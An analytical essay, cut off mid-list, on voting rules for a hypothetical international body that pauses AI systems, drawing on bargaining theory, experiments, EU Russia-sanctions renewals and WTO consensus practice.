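Under unanimity, an equilibrium with wasteful delay always exists. Every party demands so much that a deal is possible only if no more than one announcement binds, and each hopes that the one will be its own. With five parties and ρ = 0.5, a deal is possible in only about 19 per cent of rounds. Miettinen and Vanberg show that an equilibrium without delay exists as well, but only if

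ρ ≥ ((n − 1) / (2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1)).

This threshold is about 0.63 for three parties, 0.82 for five and 0.92 for ten. Firmer commitments help because asking for more usually prevents a deal when announcements nearly always bind. If announcements often fail, a party can ask for more and hope that the others will have to back down.

Requiring one vote fewer than unanimity eliminates the delay in this model. The proposer can leave out whoever demands the most, so each party tries to demand slightly less than the others.

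People may commit themselves less aggressively than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. A proposer suggested a division, which a responder could accept or reject. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When only the responder could make a binding demand in advance, a self-interested responder would have demanded 10 euros, but responders asked for about half the money or a little more. In the later rounds, almost every pair reached a deal. This is encouraging, but five governments weighing lost revenue against the risk of a disaster may not have a compromise as obvious as two people splitting cash in half.

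### How people use a veto in experiments

The Oxford experiment described earlier, in which groups of three divided a shrinking £20, shows how much a veto changes ordinary bargaining. Miller and Vanberg report that 87 per cent of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity. Part of the gap arises because three people have to agree instead of two. But people were also more likely to reject the same offer under unanimity. In theory, an offer of about 30 per cent should be just enough to win a vote under either rule, but people rejected such offers 64 per cent of the time under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule.

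The tough bargainers probably gained little. In 22 cases under unanimity, a person voted against the proposal that the computer had selected to count. Those proposals gave the objectors 28 per cent of the money on average, and the next round's proposals gave them 32 per cent. But by then the pot had shrunk from £20 to £18, so their average share rose only from £5.60 to £5.76, while the other two members' combined share fell from £14.40 to £12.24. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that holding out can cost the others far more than it gains the objector.

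Majority rule had a different drawback. In the last ten games, more than three-quarters of proposals under it gave one member nothing. The possibility of being excluded makes people reasonable, but it also means a majority can ignore someone.

In one respect, the experiment probably understates the problem for a halt body with a run default. Delay cost every student money, but in the five-party example the fifth party keeps earning from the system during a delay, so it can wait.

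A large halt body would probably take longer to agree than a small one, but requiring unanimity might not add any more delay in the large body than in the small one. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) compared groups of three and seven and found that proposals failed more often in the larger groups under both majority and unanimity rule. They had expected the gap between the two rules to widen with group size, but it did not. This is some evidence against the commitment model, in which extra parties make agreement harder only under unanimity.

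### When a veto makes a group wait for something better

All of these studies treat delay as a loss. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2023) reports an experiment in which waiting was often the better choice, and its results favour unanimity.

The participants were 288 students at the University of California, San Diego. In each game, groups of three could divide $24 at once or wait. After every round without a deal, there was a 20 per cent chance that the game would end and everyone would get nothing. If it continued, the pot was equally likely to be $24 or a larger sum, which was $48 in some sessions and $96 in others. In further sessions the pot was always $24. The students could message one another before each proposal.

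Holding out for $48 is worth $32 on average, so a group should not settle for $24. Under unanimity, each member can count on a share of the larger pot and has good reason to wait. Under majority rule, a proposer can keep $14.40 of the $24, give $9.60 to one partner and leave the third person with nothing. In theory the partner should accept, because the next proposer might leave them out.

| How often groups failed to divide $24 | Unanimity | Majority rule |
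|---|---|---|
| When the pot might grow to $48 | 80% | 54% |
| When the pot might grow to $96 | 95% | 73% |
| When the pot could not grow | 26% | 8% |

Unanimity produced more of the failures in the first two rows, which were usually good for the group, and more of those in the last row, which were a waste. The difficulty of getting three people to agree does not fully explain the difference. In the $48 sessions, groups rejected proposals to divide the small pot 58 per cent of the time under unanimity and 7 per cent under majority rule. That 51-point gap is much larger than the 18-point gap in the last row. In almost half of these rejections under unanimity, a single vote stopped the group from settling too early.

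Whether this supports unanimity in a halt body depends on the default. With a pause default, four parties might want to restart a system early because they would share the profits while the fifth bore much of the risk. The fifth party's veto would make them wait for better evidence or give that party a share of the profits. With a run default, a veto keeps the system running while the parties wait, and better evidence won't help if the system has already done irreversible harm. The students also knew the size of the larger pot and the odds of getting it, whereas a halt body may not know whether another six months of testing would settle anything.

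### The fear of being locked in

In all of these experiments, a deal ended the game. But a body that decides on halts keeps meeting, and if its decisions stay in force until it changes them, a vote to halt also makes the halt the default for the next vote.

Suppose a party gains 5 from a halt now. There is a 50 per cent chance that running the system later will prove safe, in which case it would be worth 20 to this party. But a restart needs every vote, and another party might block it. If the chance of that is 40 per cent, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 = 4. This is less than 5, so the party agrees to the halt. If the chance is 60 per cent, the expected loss is 6, and the party refuses, even though it wants the system stopped today. In general, a party accepts a halt if

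g > s × b × V,

where g is its gain from the halt, s the chance that the system later proves safe, b the chance that somebody then blocks the restart, and V the value of running the system at that point. In this example, the party changes its vote when b passes 50 per cent.

A small chance of obstruction from each party is enough to reach that point. If each of the four other parties independently had a 16 per cent chance of blocking a restart, the chance of at least one block would be about 50 per cent. In a body of ten, with nine others able to block, about 7.4 per cent each would be enough.

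Here, making it difficult to restart AI systems keeps dangerous ones running, because a party that expects a halt to become permanent votes against it. People usually defend such restrictions as a way to keep dangerous systems off.

The same fear can prevent a restart. Suppose a party would gain 5 if a stopped system ran now, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the system will prove dangerous and the party will lose 200 unless the body halts it again. The party should refuse the restart if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that another party would block the new halt.

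### Why positions harden

Dziuda and Loeper (2010) analyse a general form of this problem in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*. (An endogenous status quo is a default set by the parties' own last decision.) In one of their examples, fiscal conservatives may agree during a recession that the government should spend more, but oppose an increase because they expect others to resist cuts when the economy recovers.

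In the basic model, two players choose between the same two options in each period, and each player's preference changes at random between periods. The existing option stays in place unless both players vote to change it, and the resulting option becomes the default for the next period.

Dziuda and Loeper solve the game backwards. In the last period there is no later vote to affect, so each player votes for what it currently prefers. In the period before, each also considers which default it wants for the next vote. The default matters only if the players disagree, so each leans towards the option it expects to favour in a disagreement. If the two lean in opposite directions, they disagree more often, which makes the default matter more and leads them to lean even further one period earlier.

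An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Two parties vote on whether a system should run. At each vote, a keen party's benefit from running the system instead of pausing it is equally likely to be any value from −5 to 15. For a cautious party, the range is −15 to 5. Their preferences are independent, and both value a benefit in the next period at 90 per cent of the same benefit now.

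| Votes still to come after this one | Chance that the keen party votes to pause | Chance that the two vote alike |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 37.5% |
| One | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| Two or more | 0% | 0% |

When one vote remains after the current one, having its preferred default at the next vote is worth about 3.7 to each party. The keen party therefore votes for a pause only if it would lose more than 3.7 by running the system now. When two votes remain, the preferred default is worth about 7.3. The keen party never loses more than 5 by running the system, so it never votes for a pause, and the cautious party never votes to run. The system stays as it is until the last two votes, even though both parties want the same thing in three periods out of eight.

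Dziuda and Loeper give an example in which sufficiently patient players almost never change the default, even though their preferences agree 64 per cent of the time. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) find that complete gridlock is possible even between players with arbitrarily similar preferences.

In the version of the model with more than two players, requiring more votes for a change makes change harder, because more players must agree, and also makes the players depart further from their honest preferences. This departure disappears under simple majority rule, because the player in the middle decides every vote and gains nothing from a favourable default. In some cases, two players with vetoes would both do better if one of them, no matter which, made all the decisions.

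Players also lean further when they expect present circumstances to pass quickly. This is a problem for a halt body if a pause lasts until everyone agrees to end it. Its members would have the most reason to refuse a pause when they want only a brief one, such as while somebody investigates an alarm.

Some of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. In the model, preferences change at random, regardless of what the players decide, whereas tests during a halt might produce evidence that brings the parties closer to agreement. The model also assumes that players think many votes ahead, which real governments may not do. The experiments above did not test this, since their participants never bargained under a default they had set themselves.

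### What an expiry clause gains and loses

If a halt expires after six months unless every party votes to renew it, no party needs to fear being locked in, because nobody can block the restart. In the lock-in example, b falls to zero, and the party votes for the halt however obstructive it thinks the others are. In the example of the keen and cautious parties, both could vote honestly if the default always returned to running, and they would agree to a pause in about 19 per cent of periods.

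Dziuda and Loeper recommend such clauses for this reason. They show that, under fairly mild conditions, the players do better in total with a suitable fixed default than with one that carries over. They also construct an exception, which arises because a default that carries over can lead players with weak preferences to give way to those with strong ones.

A halt that lapses without unanimous renewal can end while the system is still dangerous. In the lock-in example, the system has a 50 per cent chance of still being dangerous after six months. In the earlier error model, at least one of five parties overlooks a danger about 67 per cent of the time, and that party's refusal to renew would end the halt. Combining these figures gives a chance of about one in three that the body lets a dangerous system restart. Parties that see the danger can also sell their votes again. If four parties each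 lose 10 in every half-year that the system runs, a holdout can ask them for up to 40 at every renewal.

An expiry clause is worth this loss of protection only if a party would refuse an open-ended halt. If the chance of a blocked restart is 60 per cent, the party in the example would refuse, so the clause provides six months of safety instead of none. If the chance is 40 per cent, the party would accept an open-ended halt, so adding the clause reduces protection without any benefit.

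The parties may not agree on which case they are in. Dziuda and Loeper point out that a player who expects the other to accept a change anyway will veto an expiry clause, so that the change becomes the next default. A cautious party could do this to make a pause permanent. A keen party could exaggerate its fear of a permanent halt to get a clause it did not need. The others would again have to guess whether it was bluffing.

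## Measures that lapse unless everyone renews them

The European Union (EU) and the World Trade Organization (WTO) have each maintained for many years a restriction that expires unless renewed. All 27 member states must agree to renew the EU's sanctions on Russia, and the WTO needed a consensus to renew its ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Both measures worked like a pause on an AI system that resumes running unless everyone agrees to extend the pause. The EU has renewed its sanctions at every recent deadline, often after a concession to the last member to agree. The WTO's ban lapsed in March 2026.

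### How the EU renews its sanctions

The EU has two sets of sanctions on Russia. The sectoral measures restrict whole areas of business, including oil, technology and finance. The individual listings freeze the assets of named people and companies and ban the people from travelling to the EU. Until the summer of 2026 both sets ran for six months at a time. The sectoral measures came up for renewal in January and July and the listings in March and September. The member states therefore had to reach four unanimous decisions a year, as the broadcaster RFE/RL noted in *Can the EU Extend Russia Sanctions Despite Hungary's Blackmail?*

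As under consensus, a member that dislikes an EU renewal can let it through by abstaining.

The six-month term was set in 2014, when much less depended on renewal than after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By March 2025, missing one deadline would have lifted the restrictions on more than 2,400 people and companies. European Pravda reported an official's estimate that a lapse could release at least €60 billion in frozen assets (*Why Hungary’s new veto could undermine both sanctions and Ukraine’s military funding*, 2025).

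Hungary had already used one of these deadlines to bargain. In September 2024 it demanded that the EU take several people off the list before it would agree to a renewal. The member states' ambassadors removed two, the racing driver Nikita Mazepin and the mother of the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, according to European Pravda's *EU ambassadors agree to remove Russian ex-racer Mazepin and Prigozhin's mother* (2024). Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were among the members that wanted to move away from six-monthly renewals at the time.

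### Two deadlines in early 2025

The sectoral measures were due to expire on 31 January 2025. Members usually renewed them without debate, but Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, wanted to wait until Donald Trump took office as US president. Trump then threatened Russia with tougher sanctions, which made waiting harder to defend. On 24 January Orbán objected instead that Ukraine had stopped carrying Russian gas to central Europe at the end of 2024, and he wanted it to reopen the route. "I pulled the handbrake", he said, as quoted in Telex's *Szijjártó approves extension of sanctions, says Hungary received requested guarantees* (2025). The next day his foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, asked for less, making Hungary's vote depend on a promise that the European Commission, the EU's executive, would act whenever someone outside the EU threatened a member's energy supply.

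On Monday 27 January, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, offered a non-binding statement. They called the integrity of energy infrastructure a matter of EU security and said they were ready to continue gas talks with Ukraine that included Hungary and Slovakia. Hungary agreed to the renewal the same day. Liboreiro (2025), in *Hungary backs down from veto threat and allows renewal of EU sanctions*, noted that Hungary had never before threatened to bring down the whole sanctions regime.

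People disagreed about what the statement was worth. Szijjártó said that Hungary had received the guarantees it had asked for. Magyar Nemzet's *Hungary Triumphs in Brussels, Minister Publishes EU Declaration* (2025) presented it as a written commitment to put pressure on Ukraine. Péter Magyar, then an opposition leader who had sat through seven years of ambassadors' meetings in Brussels, thought it was worth nothing. Kallas told RFE/RL and other reporters that it had meant something to Hungary, "so that mattered". In a concession like this one, the other parties give up very little and the holdout still gets something to show at home.

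The listings came next, with a deadline of midnight on Saturday 15 March. Ambassadors tried to agree on the Monday, the Wednesday and the Thursday of that week, and Hungary blocked the renewal each time. They reached a deal on the Friday, less than 48 hours before the listings would have expired. As Liboreiro reported in *Hungary drops veto and agrees to prolong EU sanctions on Russian individuals* (2025), the EU released four living people:

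- Gulbahor Ismailova, the sister of the Russian-Uzbek metals billionaire Alisher Usmanov
- Viatcheslav Moshe Kantor, a Russian businessman with large holdings
- Mikhail Degtyaryov, Russia's sports minister
- Vladimir Rashevsky, a businessman against whom the legal case was weak

Hungary had wanted the first three people taken off the sanctions list, but it had asked for eight removals according to European Pravda's sources, or nine according to Aris (2025), in *EU is discussing plan to sidestep Hungary’s veto on renewing sanctions*. Eunews reported that the banker Mikhail Fridman, whose removal Hungary had pressed for, stayed on the list. The EU removed three dead people at the same time.

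Szijjártó defended Hungary's resistance by saying the sanctions had cost the country €19 billion over three years, according to The Budapest Times (2025). In March he argued that renewal could undermine fragile peace talks between the United States, Ukraine and Russia, according to Hungarian Conservative's *Hungary Lifts Veto on Sanctions Renewal as Ukraine Ceasefire Remains in Limbo*. Officials in Brussels replied that the conditions for lifting sanctions did not exist.

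One rough way to judge a holdout's stated reason is to ask whether the concession it accepted addressed that reason. In January it partly did, because Hungary had complained about energy and got a statement about energy. In March the concession was the removal of three names, which did little to address Hungary's stated concern. If renewing 2,400 listings endangered the peace talks, renewing them without those three names would have endangered the talks almost as much. Hungary may still have believed its argument.

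After these two episodes, officials looked for a way to keep the sanctions without Hungary's vote. EU sanctions rest on two nearly identical legal texts. Only one needs unanimous renewal, while the other stays in force until a qualified majority (a weighted majority of the member states) repeals it. Some lawyers thought the second text might be enough by itself. RFE/RL reported other ideas, such as replacing the sanctions with tariffs, copying them into national law, or proposing new sanctions just to drop them in return for Hungary's vote. A diplomat said the plan to rely on the second text stood on "very shaky legal grounds". The member states kept renewing the sanctions unanimously, but in December 2025 they moved the Russian central bank's frozen assets to another legal basis, Article 122 of an EU treaty, so that the freeze no longer needed a vote every six months.

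A halt body could face the same problem if its founding agreement left it unclear whether a pause continues after a failed renewal. A government that thought the pause had ended would let its companies restart their systems, while the others accused it of a breach.

### What changed in 2026

The renewals in the second half of 2025 went through. When the listings next came up, in March 2026, Slovakia pushed to have Usmanov and Fridman taken off the list and warned that it might block the whole renewal. Hungary supported the request but dropped its own demands and did not join a veto. Slovakia, now alone, gave way a few hours before the deadline, according to Belga News Agency's *EU extends Russia sanctions after last-minute deal*. Both billionaires stayed on the list. The EU removed seven other people, but five were dead and its own legal advisers thought the cases against the other two were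 weak. Latvia's Foreign Ministry, in *EU Member States agree to extend sanctions against Russia* (2026), said that it had opposed any politically motivated removals.

Slovakia's motives are harder to explain than Hungary's. A Reuters report in the Straits Times attributes Slovakia's resistance over the years to its relations with Moscow, which are better than those of most EU states, though a Slovak minister would presumably explain it differently. Slovakia had also lost the transit of Russian gas through Ukraine and, like Hungary, said this would devastate its economy.

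In April 2026 Orbán lost an election after 16 years in power. Within weeks the EU approved a loan to Ukraine and a new sanctions package that Hungary had been holding up. His defeat also gave other governments a chance to change the renewal cycle, and in May diplomats from several northern countries pushed for yearly renewals, as Kohanets (2026) reported in *EU Weighs One-Year Russia Sanctions Renewal Cycle as Orbán Era Ends*. The leaders agreed at their June summit. The sectoral measures now run for twelve months, to 31 July 2027, according to *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

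The September renewal of the listings was the hardest of all, which suggests that Orbán had not been the whole problem. Slovakia again asked for Usmanov to be taken off the list, and this time France joined it. The other 25 members disagreed. Luxembourg then asked for Fridman to be taken off as well. The listings were due to expire on 15 September, and members had not agreed on a six-month renewal, so the ambassadors extended them by seven days (The Straits Times, *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal*, 2026).

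France did not object to the sanctions. A French diplomat called it one of the countries most committed to increasing pressure on Russia, but said that it faced "a specific national security issue". Meduza's *EU agrees to lift sanctions on Russian billionaires* (2026) summarises press reports that Azerbaijan was holding a French businessman, whom a court in Baku had sentenced to ten years for spying, and that France wanted the sanctions on Usmanov lifted as part of a deal to free the businessman. Turkey and Uzbekistan had also lobbied for Usmanov. Luxembourg supported Fridman, who had sued the country for $16 billion in 2024 over the freezing of his assets.

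On 21 September the ambassadors settled on a deal to take the two men off the list in return for renewing everything else for three years. Latvia then refused. Its prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, agreed that 36 months would be the right step but objected to delisting the men in exchange, and he acknowledged that the entire list would be at risk without an agreement, as quoted in Meduza's *Latvia blocks EU sanctions relief for Russian businessmen Usmanov and Fridman* (2026). Later on 22 September Latvia abstained, which let the deal through, and imposed national sanctions on both men. Belgium also abstained, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026). The listings now run until 22 September 2029, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Ukraine's territorial integrity* (2026).

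Latvia wanted the sanctions at least as much as any other member, so the threat of a lapse worked best against it, and it gave in. Slovakia failed to get Usmanov off the sanctions list in March, when it was isolated, but succeeded six months later alongside France. One vote was legally enough to block the renewal both times, which suggests that a small state found it much harder politically to use that vote alone.

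### How often the sanctions nearly lapsed

The EU faced nine regular renewals between September 2024 and September 2026. At least one member openly withheld consent in at least five of them.

| Renewal | Who held out | What the others conceded | Renewed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, listings | Hungary | Two names | Six months |
| January 2025, sectoral | Hungary | A non-binding statement on energy | Six months |
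| March 2025, listings | Hungary | Three names | Six months |
| March 2026, listings | Slovakia, with some support from Hungary | Neither of the two names it wanted | Six months |
| September 2026, listings | Slovakia, France and Luxembourg, then Latvia | Two names | Three years |

The sanctions did not lapse in any of the nine. The list grew from about 2,300 people and organisations in September 2024 to more than 3,000 two years later, so the concessions did little to weaken the measure as a whole. This record is evidence against the view that expiry clauses are too dangerous for an important restraint.

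But nine renewals are a small sample. If each had carried a 10 per cent chance of failure, the EU would still have had about a 39 per cent chance of getting through all nine. The members were evidently worried about a failure too, since they lengthened both cycles as soon as they could. Under the old timetable they would have faced twelve renewals in the three years to September 2029, compared with four under the new one if the sectoral measures stay on a yearly cycle.

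### The duty ban that lapsed

In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as films, music and software downloaded from abroad. They made this moratorium temporary and kept renewing it, usually for about two years at a time. Some developing countries complained that it cost them customs revenue.

In November 2025 the United States proposed making the moratorium permanent. Trade ministers discussed the proposal at a conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, where the United States revised its offer more than once. The talks ended early on 30 March without a decision, and the moratorium lapsed after 28 years.

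In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative said that 164 members had agreed to extend the moratorium to the end of 2030, but that Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. Jamieson Greer, who heads the office, said that the two countries "would rather let it lapse after 28 years" than do the right thing.

In another account, the United States was the one that refused, because it turned down a shorter extension. Greer did not mention this, but he complained that members could not agree to extend the moratorium "for longer than two years", which suggests that a two-year extension was available.

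Both versions could be true. Suppose a keen party and a wary party each assign the following invented values to the possible outcomes.

| | Long extension | Two-year extension | Lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen party | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Wary party | −2 | 1 | 0 |

If the chair proposes the long extension, the wary party blocks it and looks like the holdout. If the chair proposes two years, both parties would gain by accepting, but the keen party may refuse in the hope of getting the long extension. It should refuse if it thinks the chance of that is above 40 per cent. The keen party is then the holdout, although it values the measure far more than the wary party does. The measure can therefore lapse even though both parties would have preferred a two-year extension.

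The same thing happened in the EU, with a better outcome. On 14 September 2026, Slovakia and France blocked a proposal to renew the whole sanctions list. A week later, Latvia blocked a proposal to renew it without two of the names. None of these governments had asked for the sanctions to end. A rule that penalised "the holdout" would have to be tied to a particular proposal, so whoever wrote the agenda could choose which government to blame.

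After Yaoundé, some members made substitute arrangements. The United States said that dozens of countries, including nearly all its main trading partners, had promised not to tax its digital exports, and it invited others to join a separate moratorium. Another group of 67 members, about 40 per cent of the WTO's membership, had already negotiated an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which bans these duties among the members that join it. Other countries were blocking the agreement's addition to the WTO's rules, so the group announced interim arrangements for it.

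In July 2026 India and Pakistan questioned these arrangements, asking on what basis the group was using the WTO's staff and its director-general without the consent of all members. The United States and Brazil, which had been on opposite sides in Yaoundé, raised similar doubts, as described in Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The group circulated written replies in late September. The substitutes bind only the countries that accept them, and restoring the moratorium for all members would require the consensus they failed to reach in Yaoundé.

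### Why one measure survived and the other did not

The EU's members had much more to lose from a missed deadline. Once a bank unfreezes an account, the owner can move the money out of reach, and a renewal a week later will not bring it back. When the duty ban lapsed, nothing happened at first, because a government that wanted to tax downloads still had to pass a tariff and find a way to collect it. The ban's supporters therefore had less reason to make concessions to win the last two votes.

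They also had an alternative to renewal. The keen party in the example would prefer a lapse to a two-year extension worth 4 if it could get promises worth 5 from other countries, but only after a lapse gave them a reason to sign. Greer said that the United States would work outside the WTO if the organisation could not deliver. The EU's members had much weaker alternatives, because many had no national sanctions laws to use instead.

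Another difference is that EU ambassadors can meet several times in a week, while WTO trade ministers meet only every couple of years. EU governments also always have other business to bargain over, from energy to loans. When the EU ran out of time in September 2026, its ambassadors agreed to a seven-day extension. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but a body that wants to keep its measures from lapsing could at least copy the EU's use of short extensions.

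### An AI pause that needs unanimous renewal

Suppose five parties pause a class of AI systems for six months and need every vote to renew the pause. If the EU's experience is a guide, they would probably renew it at most deadlines, and at about half of all deadlines some party would ask for something in return for its vote. The harm would depend on what the party asked for. A statement about energy, or help in a trade dispute, would leave the pause intact.

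An exemption would be much more dangerous in an AI pause than in EU sanctions. The EU could release two people from a list of 3,000 and keep nearly all of its sanctions, because each listing works more or less separately. A pause on 3,000 AI systems could fail completely if the parties exempted only the most capable one. The government most likely to demand an exemption is the one whose company is building that system. A halt body could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that parties may not trade exemptions for renewal votes, and that any exemption needs a separate decision based on evidence about the system. A determined holdout could still refuse to renew until it got an exemption.

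The September 2026 deal also shows how outsiders can exploit the rule. Neither Azerbaijan nor Fridman has a vote in the EU, but Azerbaijan held a prisoner whom France wanted back, and Fridman could sue a small country for an enormous sum. Each could put pressure on one government without having to persuade all 27. A developer whose system had been stopped would likewise need to win over only one of the five parties, through lobbying, litigation or a promise of investment. In Meduza's *A triumph of money, filth, and hypocrisy* (2026), the Russian opposition politician Leonid Volkov complained that Fridman had not changed anything to earn his release. If developers come to expect releases of this kind, they will have less reason to spend money making their systems safer.

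Longer terms would give holdouts fewer chances to block renewal. Suppose each renewal has a 5 per cent chance of failing, whatever its length. A pause meant to last ten years would need 19 renewals on a six-month cycle and would have a 62 per cent chance of lapsing early. With yearly renewals the chance falls to 37 per cent, and with three-year terms to 14 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because a holdout can demand more for a vote that decides three years than for one that decides six months. To get its three-year renewal, the EU had to drop two of the richest people from the list. Longer terms also bring back the fear of being locked in, and they keep safe systems stopped for longer.

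Regular reviews also have some value. In four renewals of the listings between March 2025 and September 2026, the EU removed twelve dead people and at least three living people against whom the case was weak. EEAS (2025) and The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions tightened until 2029, targeting 3,000 linked to Russia's war* (2026) record two of these reviews. An AI pause would also include mistakes, such as halting a system that turned out to be harmless, and a fixed date would make the parties look for them. But a permanent measure can have review deadlines too, and the EU could have removed dead people from its list every six months even if its sanctions had been permanent.

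The WTO's experience points to a different failure, in which every party wants the pause to continue and it ends anyway. Four parties might insist on two more years while the fifth would accept only six months. One remedy is to let each party name the longest extension it will accept and then automatically adopt the shortest, which here would be six months. A party that wanted two years would gain nothing by naming a different figure, since any figure above six months would leave the result unchanged and any figure below it would shorten the pause. It also could not block the six-month extension in the hope of a longer one. The rule would not stop a party from naming zero to win concessions in exchange for its vote, so it would have helped in Yaoundé only if Brazil and Turkey really were willing to accept two years.

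A lapse matters more when the parties can't undo it. WTO members can restore the duty ban next year and lose only the trade that duties discouraged in the meantime. A halt body may not be able to usefully restore a pause. If it stopped a training run a few days from completion, a one-week lapse would let the developer finish the model. The developer or a thief could then copy it, and a renewed pause would apply to a system that already existed in several places. A lapse would matter less for a run with months of work left, because the parties would have time to vote again.

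An AI agreement could delay the restart of systems after a pause lapses, for example by requiring developers to give 60 days' notice before they resume. The pause would still end unless everyone renewed it, but the parties would have two months to change their minds before anyone trained or released a model. European Pravda noted that if the EU had missed its March 2025 deadline, it would have had a short time for a late agreement anyway, because the legal steps needed to release the assets were slow.

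## Measures that continue unless everyone ends them

Some institutions have dealt with holdouts by reversing the default, so that a measure takes effect or stays in force unless the members agree to stop it. A member can then no longer block or end the measure by withholding its vote. The WTO did this for trade rulings in 1995, and the UN Security Council has done it with sanctions on Iraq and Iran. The EU did something similar in December 2025, when it removed the expiry date from its freeze on the Russian central bank's assets. The equivalent for AI would be a pause with no end date.

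### How the WTO stopped losers from blocking rulings

Before 1995, governments brought trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that preceded the WTO. A panel of outside experts heard the complaint and wrote a report, which became binding only if the member governments adopted it by consensus. The losing government was one of those members, so it could block the ruling against it.

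Accused governments blocked reports less often than one might expect. According to *GATT disputes*, a history compiled by the WTO secretariat, 316 disputes led to 136 reports, of which the members adopted 96, or 71 per cent. The accused government blocked 28, about one in five, and 12 went unadopted for other reasons. The secretariat worked through the archives case by case, so its figure is probably better than Boklan and Bahri's, which puts the share of blocked cases at almost half. The system worked much less well by the end, when members adopted only 11 of the 27 reports issued from 1990 to 1995.

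The 71 per cent may overstate how well the old rule worked, since some governments presumably never brought complaints that they expected the other side to veto. It also reflects an incentive that a halt body might lack. Among the adopted reports, the United States was both the most frequent complainant and the most frequent defendant. A country in that position has a reason to accept some defeats, because it wants other countries to accept theirs. In a halt body, one or two states with large AI industries might be subject to nearly every halt, and they would gain little from a habit of mutual consent.

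Since 1995 the WTO has used reverse consensus to set up panels, adopt panel reports, adopt appeal reports and authorise retaliation. Each of these steps goes ahead unless every member, including the one that brought the case, agrees to stop it. Boklan and Bahri noted in 2021 that members had never reached such an agreement.

An example of these steps is the dispute between Brazil and the United States over extra US duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on Brazilian goods, with some exemptions. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) describes the early stages.

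1. The two governments held consultations on 25 September 2026 and failed to settle.
2. On 24 November Brazil asked for a panel. The United States objected, and at a first request one objection is enough.
3. If Brazil puts the request on the agenda again, the members must set up the panel unless all of them, Brazil included, agree not to.
4. Once the panel has reported, the members adopt its report within 60 days unless all of them reject it or one side appeals.
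5. If the United States loses and does not comply, Brazil can ask to retaliate with trade restrictions of its own. The members grant this too unless everyone objects, although the United States can ask an arbitrator to reduce the amount.

The objection in November therefore gained the United States only a delay. A delay is also possible when both sides want one. At the same meeting, China and Turkey asked for more time before the members considered a report on Turkey's treatment of Chinese electric vehicles, and the others agreed.

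The fourth step can fail because the drafters removed the veto over rulings but kept it over the appointment of appeals judges. The United States has used that veto to block appointments to the WTO's appeals court, which now has no judges. A losing government can still appeal to it, and the members cannot adopt the report while the appeal is pending. Brazil can therefore be sure of getting a panel, but not a binding ruling.

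### When nobody can correct a ruling

Governments saw a danger in automatic rulings before they agreed to them. Lamp (2025), in *Arrested norm development*, quotes a 1988 comment by the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor. The Community said that a government with a veto was "both judge and jury in its own case", but that a panel could bind a government without one to a reading of the treaty it had never accepted.

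The 1995 agreement was meant to deal with both problems. Rulings would pass automatically, but the members kept the exclusive authority to adopt official interpretations of the treaty, which they could use to correct a panel's mistakes. An interpretation legally needs the support of three-quarters of the members, but in practice it needs the support of all of them, and they have adopted none in thirty years.

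Lamp explains that under GATT, a government that disliked a panel's reading could reject the report, but correcting a reading is now much harder. The government has to start a separate procedure, propose an alternative reading and persuade almost all the other members, who may expect a concession in return even if the new reading only restores what everyone originally agreed. Andrew Stoler, one of the US negotiators, later recalled that the United States had wanted the procedure to be unusable because it feared that developing countries would use it to undo parts of the deal. The United States then became the member most unhappy with the rulings. Having helped to close off this remedy, it turned to blocking the appointment of judges.

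Lamp argues that the backlash could not have developed if members had corrected the rulings they disliked. That seems a little strong, since a government that keeps losing cases may turn against a court however good the correction procedure is. But there was an imbalance, because a ruling took effect unless every member opposed it, while a correction needed every member's support. A halt body would have the same imbalance if halts took effect automatically and lifting them required unanimity.

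It could still borrow the other half of the WTO's design, in which a complaint succeeds only if outside experts uphold it. Suppose any one of five parties could impose a halt that stood until all five agreed to lift it. In the error model used earlier, where each party overlooks a danger 20 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, this body would stop 23 per cent of safe systems, the same share as under a pause default. Suppose instead that a party could only refer a system to three evaluators, whose majority finding took effect unless all five parties rejected it. If the evaluators were as fallible as the parties and all their errors were independent, the body would stop only about 0.16 per cent of safe systems. It would leave about 10 per cent of dangerous ones running, compared with 67 per cent under unanimity with a run default.

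But a trade panel often takes a year or more. Evaluators of a running AI system would have to work much faster, or the body would have to pause the system while they worked.

### The freeze on Russia's central bank

The EU reversed the default for a measure that was already in force. It froze the Russian central bank's assets in 2022, and for more than three years the freeze, like the EU's other sanctions on Russia, would lapse unless member states unanimously renewed it every six months. On 12 December 2025 the Council, in which the member governments vote, replaced these renewals with an indefinite ban on transferring the assets. Fortune (2025) put their value at about €210 billion. Most of the assets are at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium.

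Hungary could have vetoed a change to the sanctions rules. The Council therefore relied on Article 122 of an EU treaty, which lets it respond to severe economic difficulties by qualified majority, on a proposal from the European Commission. This required an economic argument for the freeze. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), Russia would spend the money on its war and on sabotage inside the EU, and member states would then face higher costs for defence, refugees and support to Ukraine.

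The freeze is meant to end when three conditions hold:

- Russia has ceased its war of aggression against Ukraine.
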